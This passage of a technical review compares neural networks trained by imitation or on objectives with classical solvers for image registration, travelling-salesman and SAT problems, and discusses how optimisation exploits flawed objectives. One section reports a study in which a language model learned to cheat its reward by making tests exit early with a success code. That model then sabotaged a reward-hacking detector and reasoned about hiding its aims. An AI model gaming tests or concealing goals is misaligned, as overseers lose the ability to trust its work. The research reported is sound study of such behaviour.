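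Jena and colleagues attribute the more favourable results in earlier papers largely to weak baselines. Five papers reported average Dice scores between 0.680 and 0.749 for ANTs, but Jena and colleagues measured 0.787. Demons scored 0.715 in one paper and 0.764 in another, but 0.802 in their tests. Their scores for five networks, however, were within 0.020 of the published ones. They suspect that earlier researchers changed the solvers' settings or stopped the solvers early to save time.

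The VoxelMorph comparison uses scores from different data. The published 0.749 for ANTs comes from aligning scans from several datasets to a standard brain and covers 30 structures, while 0.787 comes from OASIS scans and covers 35. ANTs scored 0.749, 0.761 and 0.776 on different test sets in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, so different data could account for much of the 0.038 difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues also searched widely for better settings because they found the defaults unsuitable for their scans, whereas Jena and colleagues found that the recommended settings worked very well. This dispute does not affect the main result, which comes from running all ten methods on the same scans.

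Fan and colleagues measured the overlap of grey matter and of white matter on four datasets that BIRNet had not trained on. BIRNet beat SyN in all eight comparisons when SyN used its default settings, but in only two when SyN's settings were tuned for each dataset.

### Label maps and a change of dataset

When Jena and colleagues repeated the OASIS experiment with networks that also trained on outlines of anatomical regions, the best networks clearly beat the solvers. LKU-Net scored 0.904 and TransMorph 0.855, compared with 0.787 for ANTs. These networks had overfitted somewhat, since they did better on their training scans than on new ones, but they still beat the solvers on new OASIS scans.

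Jena and colleagues call these networks "supervised", a word with several meanings in this field. *Deformable Registration of Brain MR Images via a Hybrid Loss* (2021) uses it only for training on solvers' deformations or simulated ones, and calls label-map supervision "weakly supervised". *Fast Symmetric Diffeomorphic Image Registration with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses it for training on either deformations or label maps. In the breast study it means training on simulated deformations. Jena and colleagues trained none of their networks on a solver's output, so their experiments compare objective training with solvers and don't directly test imitation.

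Jena and colleagues took the networks trained on OASIS and tested them on CUMC12, LPBA40, MGH10 and IBSR18, the four datasets Yang and colleagues had used. On these datasets, training with OASIS label maps no longer gave a significant advantage over training the same networks on similarity alone. FireANTs, Greedy, ANTs and NiftyReg consistently did better than the networks, of which SynthMorph was the most robust.

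Each of these datasets has its own regions and its own rules for outlining them, so a network trained to align the OASIS regions was tested on new targets as well as new images. Balakrishnan and colleagues had already noted that label maps can help when testing uses the same regions as training. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of different images from that of different outlines. Either way, a hospital with its own scanner and labelling rules could not count on the OASIS result.

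Jena and colleagues recommend a network only to users who have a large labelled dataset and will apply the network to images of the same kind. They recommend classical solvers for everyone else. Their evidence covers only one type of brain scan, and they did not test hybrids of networks and solvers.

### Later claims of robustness

Shao and Joshi (2025), in *Domain-Shift Immunity in Deep Deformable Registration via Local Feature Representations*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that registration networks are inherently immune to a change of image type because they estimate deformations from local features such as edges, not from overall appearance. To test this, they built the network UniReg. Its first layers come from a network trained on ordinary photographs and stay fixed, so registration training can't adapt them to one kind of image. They trained UniReg on a single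 dataset, and it performed comparably to classical tools on other kinds of image.

Shao and Joshi use "immune" to mean only that a network still produces a meaningful deformation on new images, not that it is as accurate as before. Jena and colleagues' networks could meet this standard and still be less accurate than ANTs. The tests also differ. Shao and Joshi used two-dimensional images, including photographs, faces and chest X-rays, and created most of their pairs by deforming an image artificially, so an exact match was possible, as in the breast study. They scored the results by image similarity, which is close to the networks' training objective, while Jena and colleagues scored the overlap of anatomical regions in different people.

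Shao and Joshi also found that conventional networks do fail when the two images are of different types, because their early layers are fitted too closely to the training images to extract matching features from both.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Supervision for Robust and Generalizable Deformable Image Registration*, accept that networks remain sensitive to such differences, as well as to image artifacts and to how much of the body a scan shows. Their remedy is to change where the program computes the loss. The network receives the original images $I_f$ and $I_m$ and predicts a deformation $\hat\varphi$, but training applies this deformation to substitute images $\tilde I_f$ and $\tilde I_m$:

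$$\ell = \mathcal{L}(\tilde I_f,\, \tilde I_m \circ \hat\varphi) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\hat\varphi).$$

If a scanner makes one side of a brain scan brighter than the other, the substitutes can be copies with the uneven brightness removed. The network learns to register the raw scans, while the loss compares the corrected copies, whose brightness is meaningful. After training, the network no longer needs the substitutes. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this on brain scans with uneven brightness, lung scans with and without the surrounding tissue, and pairs of different scan types. They report strong resilience in all three cases and no loss of performance on clean data.

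This is the objective-training counterpart of Yang and colleagues' work with T1 and T2 scans. In both cases, the training signal comes from an easier pair of images than the one the network receives.

| Study | Training signal | Test images | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Imitation | Other brain datasets, with equalized brightness | Overlap of regions | Close to the network's own solver and on par with leading solvers from a 2009 evaluation |
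| Fan and colleagues | Both | Other brain datasets | Overlap of grey and white matter | Similar to a tuned solver |
| Jena and colleagues | Similarity, with or without label maps | Other brain datasets | Overlap of regions | Below the best solvers |
| Shao and Joshi | Similarity | Photographs, faces and X-rays, mostly with artificial deformations | Image similarity | Comparable to a solver |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Similarity of substitute images | Scans with artifacts, different coverage or different types | Overlap or distance between landmarks | Resilient to these changes |

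Most of the disagreement comes from these differences in data and scoring. Fan and colleagues and Jena and colleagues shared three test datasets, but grey and white matter differ in brightness, so matching brightness aligns them more easily than individual regions. Yang and colleagues compared their student with both the solver it had copied and others, and report accuracy on par with the state of the art. But the other solvers' results came from a 2009 evaluation, which predates solvers such as FireANTs, and the comparison included no network trained on similarity. The student's good results on new datasets therefore don't show that imitation transfers better than similarity training. The small cubes may have helped because they forced the network to rely on local detail, which Shao and Joshi credit for robustness.

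### Two ways to minimize the same proxy

For tours, a solver's answer gives a student the best possible value of the objective, which objective training has to search for. A registration solver only tries to minimize image dissimilarity, usually measured by the same kind of score that a similarity-trained network minimizes. Copying its deformations therefore adds no information about anatomy. Copying can make training easier, or carry over an answer from an easier pair of images, but it also passes on the solver's settings.

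A difference in the objective also matters less in registration than it does for tours, where a 33% longer tour is 33% worse. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the single network's energy was 33% to 61% higher than the solver's, but its median overlap was only about 1% to 4% lower. A student may therefore align anatomy almost as well as its solver despite doing much worse on the objective, and a network that beats the solver on the objective may gain little that a doctor would notice.

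In these experiments, the largest gains in anatomical accuracy came from label maps, which contain information that neither the solver nor the similarity score has. These gains lasted only as long as the scans and outlines stayed the same. The choice between imitation and similarity training made less difference.

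## How models exploit flaws in an objective

Image similarity leaves out much of the anatomy, so a network can raise its score with an anatomically implausible deformation. This is an example of exploitation, which means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not intend. Exploitation can happen only if some bad answers score well and there is enough optimization to find them.

If an objective measures only tour length, a model can get a perfect score by staying in the first city, which gives a length of zero. Designers prevent this by measuring only valid tours, which visit every city once. A network that builds a tour city by city can choose only among unvisited cities, so all its tours are valid, and a shorter valid tour is always better. A model trained on this objective can't exploit it unless the program that checks and measures the tours has a bug.

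Relaxed and proxy objectives are easier to exploit than exact ones. A relaxed objective replaces rules with penalties so that training can use gradients, but an answer that breaks the rules may have a lower loss than any valid one. A program can fix this by converting the output into a valid answer and scoring that instead. A proxy objective can rank valid answers in the wrong order. This is harder to fix because designers usually choose a proxy when they can't compute what they really want.

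### Penalties in place of rules

Min, Bai and Gomes (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning for Solving the Travelling Salesman Problem*, trained a graph neural network on a relaxed tour objective. Li, Ma and colleagues include this loss in their benchmark. The network's output is a table $T$ with a row for each city and a column for each position in the tour. Column $t$ contains each city's probability of being at position $t$, so every column adds up to 1. From this table the program computes a score for each link:

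$$H_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} T_{i,t}\,T_{j,t+1},$$

where position $n+1$ means position 1. If the program drew a city for each position independently, $H_{ij}$ would be the expected number of times that city $j$ directly follows city $i$. With $c_{ij}$ for the distance between the two cities, the loss is

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i \Big(\sum_t T_{i,t} - 1\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i H_{ii} + \sum_{i,j} c_{ij} H_{ij}.$$

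The first term penalizes any city whose visit probabilities don't add up to one. The second penalizes self-loops, in which the tour stays in the same city for two positions in a row. The third is the expected tour length.

If every row and column of $T$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the first two terms vanish and the third is the length of a real tour. But an output can also have a low loss without being a tour. Min and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no theoretical guarantee" that the loss measures the quality of a solution.

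The four-city rectangle from earlier illustrates some of these outputs. Its sides AB and CD are 10 units long, and BC and DA are 1 unit long.

| Output | Visit penalty, before $\lambda_1$ | Self-loops, before $\lambda_2$ | Expected length | Loss compared with the best tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (the best tour) | 0 | 0 | 22 | Same |
| A, D, A, D | 4 | 0 | 4 | Lower if $\lambda_1 < 4.5$ |
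| Every city equally likely at every position | 0 | 1 | 21.05 | Lower if $\lambda_2 < 0.95$ |
| A or C at positions 1 and 3, B or D at positions 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 22 | Same for all weights |

The second output goes back and forth along one short side and never visits B or C. The third contains no information. The last is harmless because it mixes the best tour with its reverse and gives no weight to the diagonals.

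Larger weights prevent crude cheats but not small ones, because a small violation barely raises a squared penalty. The relaxed loss that Gaile and colleagues used has a weight of 5 on length and 1 on each penalty. Suppose visiting one city adds 0.2 to the length of a tour in a square with sides of length 1. The network can move a tenth of the probability from that city's two links to the direct link between its neighbours. The length term then falls by 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1, while the penalties rise by at most 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The loss is therefore lower than for the real tour, even though the output partly skips a city.

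Training does not always exploit a flaw in the loss. When Min and colleagues trained an ordinary graph network on 100-city problems, it gave almost every link a score of about 0.01, the result of making every city equally likely at every position. On the rectangle, this output can beat the best tour. But with 100 random cities, its expected length is about 52, while the best tour averages 7.8. The network had got stuck because repeatedly averaging over all the other cities had made the cities indistinguishable. A different graph network trained on the same loss did not have this problem.

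### How decoding repairs the output

Min and colleagues use the link scores only to guide a search for a tour. Their program keeps the ten highest-scoring links for each city and starts from a random, complete tour. It then exchanges a few links at a time, guided partly by the scores, and accepts only shorter tours. Every tour in the search is valid, and the program compares them by their true length. A flaw in the training loss can waste search time or exclude a good link, but it can't change how the program measures a tour's length.

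On 100-city problems, the retained links included 99.8% of the best tour's links on average, and all of them in 780 of 1,000 problems. The search had to consider about 583 links instead of 4,950. At 1,000 cities, the final optimality gap was 1.18%.

A strong search can also hide weaknesses in what the network has learned. In *On Size and Hardness Generalization in Unsupervised Learning*, Min and Gomes (2024) varied the number of columns in $T$ for 1,000-city problems. When the program kept five links per city, a network with 500 columns captured 82.7% of the best tour's links and had a gap of 2.07% after the search, while one with 1,500 columns captured 94.9% and had a gap of 1.41%. When the program kept twenty links per city, both networks captured practically all of the best tour's links, and the gaps were 1.20% and 1.16%.

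*Position* (2024) objects that training ignores the search that follows, so a good training result does not show how useful the scores will be. *Structure As Search* (2025) avoids the search by having the model produce a permutation, an ordering in which each city appears once. The answer is therefore always a valid tour, as it is when a network builds the tour city by city.

### Similar images, wrong anatomy

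In registration, an answer can have the right form and an excellent score and still be wrong. In a row of four voxels with brightness 3, 7, 7 and 2, a deformation that swaps the two middle voxels leaves the brightness values unchanged, so the similarity score stays the same. But real tissue cannot change places with its neighbour. The roughness term in the objective penalizes the swap but does not forbid it.

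A perfectly smooth deformation can also be wrong. *Solving the where problem and quantifying geometric variation in neuroanatomy* notes that moving tissue along lines of equal brightness does not change how an image looks, so infinitely many deformations generally match equally well.

*Image Similarity and Tissue Overlaps as Surrogates for Image Registration Accuracy* (2012) gives an extreme example, Torsten Rohlfing's Completely Useless Registration Tool. The program sorts the pixels of both images by brightness and pairs them by rank, regardless of where they lie in the brain. The resulting image matches the target almost perfectly, but the correspondence is anatomically meaningless. The tool scored extremely well on image similarity and on the overlap of tissue types such as grey and white matter, because brightness largely indicates tissue type. Only the overlap of small, localized regions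 reliably revealed that the registration was wrong.

Fan and colleagues' tests on new datasets (see the previous section) used the overlap of grey and white matter, so they are weaker evidence than tests on individual regions.

The same flaw can mislead researchers. In 2011 a leading journal published a registration method whose inventors had judged it by image similarity alone. Rohlfing and Avants (2012), in *"Nonparametric Local Smoothing" is not image registration*, tested the method on the inventors' own data and found that it did not compute accurate deformations, and that even the useless tool scored better on similarity.

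### Testing a deformation for folds

The usual test for swapped tissue is the Jacobian determinant. If $\varphi(x)$ is the position to which the deformation sends point $x$, the determinant at that point is

$$J(x) = \det\left(\frac{\partial \varphi_i}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

$J$ is the factor by which the deformation changes a very small volume. A value of 1 means the volume is unchanged, and 0.5 means it is halved. A negative value means the volume has been turned inside out, which is called a fold. Where tissue folds, several points land on the same place and the deformation has no inverse. Researchers also use $J$ to measure how much a brain region has grown or shrunk, and a negative volume makes no sense there.

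A computer stores $\varphi$ only at the voxels, so it has to estimate the derivatives from differences. The standard choice is the central difference, which in one dimension is

$$\frac{\varphi(k+1) - \varphi(k-1)}{2}.$$

Suppose five voxels lie at positions 1 to 5 and only the third moves, to 4.5. It has now passed the fourth, so the tissue has folded. Yet the central differences at the second, third and fourth voxels are 1.75, 1 and 0.25, all positive, and the one at the third voxel doesn't depend on that voxel's own position.

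Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration*, call this the checkerboard problem. In their two-dimensional example, the middle point could move outside the image without changing the result of its own test. They instead divide the space between voxels into triangles, or tetrahedra in three dimensions, and check whether the deformation reverses any of them. This takes four tests per point in two dimensions and ten in three.

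On 19 pairs of brain scans from OASIS, central differences, which skip the voxel itself, detected folds at an average of 40,418 voxels in VoxelMorph's deformations, or 2.8% of the brain. Forward and backward differences, which include the voxel, detected folds at 94,344. For SyN, the counts were 206 and 278. Liu and colleagues attribute low counts to strong smoothing, and SyN minimizes an objective too, so the comparison does not show that networks fold tissue because they trained on an objective.

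Even these finer tests assume that the deformation is linear within each small piece, but most software interpolates in a more complicated way. *Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (Zhao, Zhou and Liao, 2026) presents a test for the deformation that the software actually applies. Within the cell formed by eight neighbouring voxels, $J$ is a polynomial, and its values always lie between the smallest and largest of a set of numbers called its Bernstein coefficients. If these are all positive, the cell has no fold. Otherwise the program divides the cell and tests the parts. Sampling a few points can miss a fold. In one of the paper's examples, $J$ is positive at the corners and centre of a cell but negative in between.

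Zhao and colleagues proved that each of 49 ANTs deformations of OASIS scans contained a fold, with a median of 10 affected cells out of 6.8 million. The central-difference test found none. They also point out that the public evaluation code of Learn2Reg, a registration contest, replaces negative determinants with positive ones before counting folds, so its count is zero for every deformation, however badly folded. Bugs in a check's code also affect any objective that relies on the check.

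### When more optimization makes the result worse

A solver can exploit image similarity even when its deformations have no folds. Zhao and colleagues' solver accepts a new deformation only if it lowers a fixed energy and provably has no folds. It did better than ANTs on OASIS but worse on IBSR18, a dataset where paired scans can differ considerably in brightness. To find out why, they divided 36 pairs from IBSR18 into three groups by the size of this difference and measured the Dice score as the solver ran.

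| Brightness difference | Dice after 15 seconds | Dice after 89 seconds | Dice for ANTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (12 pairs) | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Largest (12 pairs) | 0.658 | 0.636 | 0.710 |

When the scans matched in brightness, further optimization improved the overlap slightly. When they didn't, it reduced the overlap in 11 of the 12 pairs, even though the energy kept falling. Meanwhile, the share of brain cells squeezed to less than half their volume rose from 18% to 31%. The solver appears to have been distorting tissue to remove a brightness difference unrelated to anatomy. This was less of a problem for ANTs and most of the other methods, because they use correlation-based measures, which such differences hardly affect.

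Zhao and colleagues carried out this analysis after seeing the poor results, but they fixed the groups and wrote down a prediction for each before the new runs. Excessive optimization explains only part of the shortfall. The solver was already well below ANTs after 15 seconds, and stopping at the time that was best on average would have recovered only about a fifth of the difference.

The experiment illustrates both conditions for exploitation. Extra optimization did harm only when there was a brightness difference, and the harm grew as optimization continued. The optimizer was a classical solver, so exploiting an objective does not require a neural network.

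### How far brightness can guide a registration

The size of the gap depends on how much brightness reveals about anatomy. Jena and colleagues measured this with mutual information,

$$MI(i;s) = H(s) - H(s \mid i),$$

where $i$ is a pixel's brightness and $s$ is its anatomical region. $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the region before seeing the brightness, and $H(s \mid i)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

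Suppose a bright region fills half of an image, and two equally dark regions fill a quarter each. The initial uncertainty about which region a pixel belongs to is 1.5 bits. A bright pixel's intensity identifies its region, but a dark pixel could belong to either of two regions, so knowing the intensity leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty leaves room for exploitation because a deformation could swap the two dark regions without changing the picture.

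The correlation with ANTs' Dice scores mentioned in the background section rises from 0.886 for a straight line to 0.933 for a logarithmic curve. The better fit suggests that each additional bit improves the overlap by less than the one before.

Jena and colleagues conclude that matching images aligns regions only to the extent that brightness identifies them. This is a useful guide but not a strict limit, because it is based on each pixel in isolation. ANTs also requires smooth deformations, so aligning a bright structure can move its dark neighbours into place. The guide can also overestimate alignment, because it is based on one image at a time. In a pair like those in IBSR18, brightness may identify the regions well within each scan, yet the same brightness may correspond to different regions in the two scans.

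Label maps supply some of the missing information, but they also give the network a new score to exploit. Zhao and colleagues tested TransMorph trained on the same 35 brain structures used for scoring. Its Dice score on those structures was 0.063 higher than that of their own solver, but the two were level on a coarser division into four tissue types. TransMorph also folded about 2% of all cells. It seems to have gained overlap on its training labels partly through impossible deformations. However, the two methods differ in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depended on the folds.

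### Whether imitation protects against exploitation

Imitation does not reward a student for exploiting flaws that the solver did not exploit. The student's loss measures the distance between its deformation and the solver's. Swapping two voxels of equal brightness increases that distance, and so does squeezing tissue to hide a brightness difference, provided that the solver did not squeeze it too.

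If the solver exploited a flaw in its objective, the student learns to do so too. With labels from Zhao and colleagues' solver on the most mismatched IBSR18 pairs, squeezed tissue would count as correct, and leaving the tissue intact would raise the student's loss. Labels from ANTs would be better for those pairs, because ANTs minimizes a less exploitable objective. How well imitation protects against such flaws thus depends on the solver's objective and how far the solver has minimized it.

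The few folds in ANTs' deformations probably matter less, because a student is unlikely to learn a pattern from about ten cells in 6.8 million. But it can easily create its own folds. If voxels are 1 mm apart and the student misplaces two neighbours by 0.6 mm each, towards each other, they swap places, and imitation penalizes this only as two small errors. Yang and colleagues' student, described in the previous section, was better protected because it predicted the momentum of a flow, and an exactly computed smooth flow cannot fold. This protection comes from the form of the output, so it would work with either training signal.

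A model trained to imitate Concorde on the travelling salesman problem has no exploits to learn from its labels, because they are valid, optimal tours. But if the model scores each link separately, its output may still not form a tour, so it needs decoding as much as a network trained on penalties does.

The registration studies above do not test these arguments about how imitation should affect exploitation, because Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues compared complete methods with different networks and amounts of smoothing. A direct test would train one network on a solver's deformations and an identical one on the solver's objective, then compare the folds and squeezed tissue they produce on image pairs with and without brightness differences.

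### Reward hacking in language models

Researchers use the term reward hacking for a language model exploiting the reward it trains on. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied its wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They chose programming tasks from the company's real training in which a model could cheat the tests that decided its reward. One cheat makes the test program quit early with the code that signals success, so the tests count as passed.

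The researchers first told the model about such cheats, either through additional training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, and it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in situations it had not been trained on. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. Standard safety training on conversations improved its behaviour there, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

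The researchers deliberately created both conditions for exploitation. They chose tasks where a program could pass the tests without being correct, and they described the cheats to the model, so it did not have to discover them by chance. The study is therefore evidence about what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not about how often an ordinary model would start cheating.

The link between cheating and other misbehaviour seems to depend on how the model interprets cheating. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated almost all the time, but other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

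A registration network, by contrast, turns two images into a deformation in one pass, without planning or any representation of a test that it might cheat. If it folds tissue, that is because training moved its parameters towards outputs with lower loss. Registration therefore supports the narrower claim that optimization can lead a model to exploit a flaw in its score without any intention to cheat. It gives no reason to expect, or to rule out, the sabotage and concealment seen in the language model.

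The argument about imitation partly applies to language models. A model that learns to program by imitating genuine solutions gets no reward for passing the tests without solving the problem. If some of the solutions do this, however, imitation trains the model to do it too, just as a registration model trained to imitate a solver reproduces squeezed tissue in the solver's output.

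## What a student inherits from its solver

A student can inherit its solver's correct answers, harmless habits and systematic errors, such as squeezing tissue because the solver did. Its users may also assume that it has the solver's method and reliability. The table lists six things that could pass from a solver to its student.

| Property of the solver | Example | Does it pass to the student? |
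|---|---|---|
| Answers | Concorde's optimal tours | Approximately, on instances like those in training |
| Tie-breaking habits | Trying "true" first for the lowest-numbered variable | Only if the student's input reveals what the rule depends on |
| Systematic errors | Deformations that always stop a little short | Yes, if the student can represent them |
| Blind spots | Two different winning moves with the same label | Yes, and the labelling can add new ones |
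| Procedure | Conflict-driven clause learning | Not from answers alone |
| Guarantees | A proof that no shorter tour exists | No |

A student does not automatically inherit its solver's procedure, because the labels usually contain only the solver's answers. Many procedures can produce the same answers on the training set, and the imitation loss is the same for all of them.

### The solver's procedure

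Li and colleagues tested whether graph neural networks learn to perform conflict-driven clause learning. They ran CaDiCaL on each formula, then added to the formula up to 1,000 of the clauses the solver had learned. Learned clauses follow from the original ones, so they don't change which assignments are solutions. But they save a backtracking solver nearly all of its search, so a network that had learned to backtrack should benefit too.

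The table gives Li and colleagues' results for NeuroSAT, in percent. All the test formulas include learned clauses. The caption in the paper swaps the two columns, but the order here matches the paper's text.

| Task and formulas | Trained on original formulas | Trained on formulas with learned clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict satisfiability, medium SR | 84.57 | 100.00 |
| Predict satisfiability, medium 3-SAT | 84.85 | 96.78 |
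| Find an assignment, medium SR | 45.51 | 51.95 |
| Find an assignment, medium 3-SAT | 16.52 | 39.00 |

Only the networks that predict satisfiability are students of the solver, since they trained on CaDiCaL's answers. The others trained on the clause loss. Neither kind made good use of the learned clauses unless it had trained on them. On 3-SAT the clauses did harm, as the same kind of network found assignments for 41.6% of the medium formulas without the clauses but 16.5% with them. On SR formulas the clauses helped a little.

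This suggests that the networks had not learned to backtrack, but a formula with hundreds of extra clauses looks unlike anything in the original training set, and a network could fail for that reason alone. The perfect score in the right-hand column may also be misleading. The clauses that a solver learns from an unsatisfiable formula lead up to a contradiction, so they may reveal that the formula is unsatisfiable without any search.

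Li and colleagues also tried to teach the procedure indirectly. Before the main training, they trained networks to produce similar representations of each formula and the same formula with learned clauses added. This changed the results by less than one percentage point. The networks' design may be an obstacle, because clause learning keeps adding clauses while these networks pass messages on a fixed graph.

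The networks' successive guesses look like greedy local search. The most similar classical solver is GSAT, which flips one variable at a time, choosing the flip that leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied and breaking ties at random. The networks flip many variables at once, and they can get stuck on a wrong assignment. NeuroSAT solved more formulas than Sparrow, a modern local search solver, when Sparrow was limited to 32 flips. Without that limit, Sparrow solved every satisfiable formula in the benchmark, as did CaDiCaL.

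Mojžíšek and colleagues describe the networks' behaviour as a continuous relaxation of MaxSAT. One such classical relaxation represents each variable as a vector of length 1 in a many-dimensional space, with one extra vector standing for "true". The solver gradually turns the vectors to satisfy as many clauses as possible. It then makes a variable true if its vector points roughly the same way as the extra one, and false otherwise.

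Their networks also keep a vector for each node and rescale it to length 1 after every round. The vectors start in random directions and gather into two groups, one for each truth value. One network trained only to predict satisfiability and never received an assignment as a label, but sorting its vectors into two clusters gave a satisfying assignment for 59.2% of the satisfiable SR40 formulas. The number of unsatisfied clauses falls steeply at first and then slowly, as it does in many optimization methods.

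The classical relaxation is convex, so it has no local optima to get stuck in. The networks do get stuck, and different random starts can lead to different answers, which is why several attempts help. This evidence is qualitative, resting mostly on the shape of the curves and pictures of the vectors. It fits the comparison to local search, because the networks and local search both gradually improve a complete guess. CaDiCaL works differently and, unlike either of them, can show that a formula has no solution.

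### The solver's guarantees

When CaDiCaL reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, it provides a refutation that a separate program can check. Mojžíšek and colleagues' assignment-finding network labels a formula unsatisfiable whenever it fails to find a solution. It therefore labels every unsatisfiable formula correctly, so its accuracy overstates how often it finds solutions when they exist. One such network solved 79.0% of satisfiable SR40 formulas but classified 89.5% of all formulas correctly, because half of them were unsatisfiable.

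By these figures, if half of 200 SR40 formulas were satisfiable, the network would label 121 of the 200 unsatisfiable, and 21 of those verdicts (17%) would be wrong. On SR400 formulas, which have ten times as many variables, the same network found only 3.0% of the solutions. Again assuming half are satisfiable, about 49% of its "unsatisfiable" verdicts would be wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

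Higher accuracy would make such errors rarer, but the verdict still would not be a proof. A solver's guarantee covers every instance because it follows from the steps the solver takes. A test score only estimates how often a student is right on instances like those in the test. A student could agree with Concorde on a million test problems and still return a poor tour on the next one. It also would not provide the lower bound that shows how far its tour could be from the shortest.

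Some answers are easy to check regardless of what produced them. For example, a user can check a satisfying assignment or a refutation from a student the same way as one from the SAT solver CaDiCaL. In these cases the guarantee of correctness comes from the check, so the user has to run it on every answer.

### A chess student that dithers in won positions

Labels can also omit information available to the solver. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess without search by imitating Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion labels. Each label was an estimated chance of winning, sorted into one of 128 equal bins. To play, a network estimates this chance for every legal move and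 picks the move with the highest estimate.

The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but it sometimes failed to finish games it had almost won. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of its usual score in hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five received the same label.

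Other large advantages are nearly as hard to tell apart. The conversion from Stockfish's score $s$ to a winning chance is

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,s}},$$

so every lead of more than about 13 pawns falls in the top bin. With many moves rated as equally good, the network picks among them more or less at random. It has no memory of its previous move either, so it can start one winning plan, switch to another, and give itself more chances to make a mistake. In one game, the smallest of the paper's three main networks passed over a mate in three for a move that led to mate in five.

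Stockfish distinguishes a quick win from a slow one, but the researchers removed that difference when they converted its scores to win percentages, and the student could not recover it. To compensate, they let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rates all five above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this.

The student's input caused a second blind spot. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position and almost nothing about earlier ones. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that sets a move's winning chance to 50% if it would cause such a draw, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

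The network's rating was only 2299 against other chess programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on, which leaves time for the network to make aimless moves instead of winning. If so, games against people partly hid this weakness. They also suggest that ratings for people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

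### Labels that make the problem easier

The way researchers produce labels can restrict what the student learns, even when every label is correct. Hard instances take a long time to solve, so researchers often generate instances whose answers they know by construction, or alter a few solved instances in ways that preserve the answer. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that such shortcuts change the problem.

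Their proof concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a formula is satisfiable. Suppose a randomized program produces instances with correct labels in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. Anyone can rerun the program with the random bits it used for an instance and confirm that it outputs that instance with that label. Those bits are therefore a short certificate for the label, whether the answer is yes or no.

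Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt, some instances of any NP-hard problem have no short certificate for the correct answer. A satisfiable formula always has one, since any satisfying assignment will do, but some unsatisfiable formulas presumably have none. No fast generator can produce those formulas with correct labels. The instances it does produce form a problem that is not NP-hard, so a student can do well on them without having learned the full problem.

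Yehuda and colleagues also construct an extreme case, an NP-hard problem for which the first bit of long enough instances from any fast generator almost always reveals the answer. A student could score nearly 100% by reading that bit.

Their experiment used a more natural problem, deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs, and a program rewrote each pair in 99 ways that kept the answer the same. The trained networks reached 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made in the same way. They did worse on a complete set of 537 million small pairs, even though answering "no" every time would have scored over 90%. Their accuracy was lower still on large pairs labelled directly by the prover. The networks had apparently learned some property of the rewriting method.

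The theorem does not apply to labels from a slow, exact solver, such as the CaDiCaL labels Li and colleagues used, but running such a solver on every training formula becomes impractical as formulas grow. Yehuda and colleagues also exempt methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning. Someone can quickly generate random formulas without knowing which are satisfiable, and train a network on the clause loss. This removes the restriction from labelling, although the formulas may still differ from those the network is later used on.

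### Answers that jump between similar instances

A solver's labels can be correct and representative but still hard to learn. Suppose two three-hour jobs share one machine. The solver may start job A at hour 0 and job B at hour 3, or the reverse, and both schedules are optimal. If small changes to the instance make the solver switch between them, a student trained to minimise squared distance may predict the average, which starts both jobs at hour 1.5, so they overlap. This is the tie-breaking problem described earlier, occurring across similar instances.

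Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Learning Hard Optimization Problems*, studied this effect in job-shop scheduling, where several machines process many jobs and the aim is to finish as early as possible. They took five standard problems and made 5,000 versions of each, slowing down a machine by different amounts. To produce the usual kind of labels, they ran a commercial solver on each version independently for up to 30 minutes. Its schedules changed abruptly even when the processing times changed smoothly.

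For the second kind, they put the versions in order and solved them one after another. Each new label $y^{(i)}$ had to be as close as possible to its neighbour's label without being a worse schedule than a reference solution $\hat y^{(i)}$:

$$y^{(i)} = \arg\min_{y}\ \|y - y^{(i+1)}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in C^{(i)},\ \ f(y) \le f(\hat y^{(i)}).$$

Here $C^{(i)}$ is the set of valid schedules for version $i$ and $f$ is the finishing time. The solver started with the slowest version and used each solution as a head start on the next, since a schedule that is valid for slow machines stays valid when the machines speed up. Producing the labels this way took 13.2 hours instead of 280.

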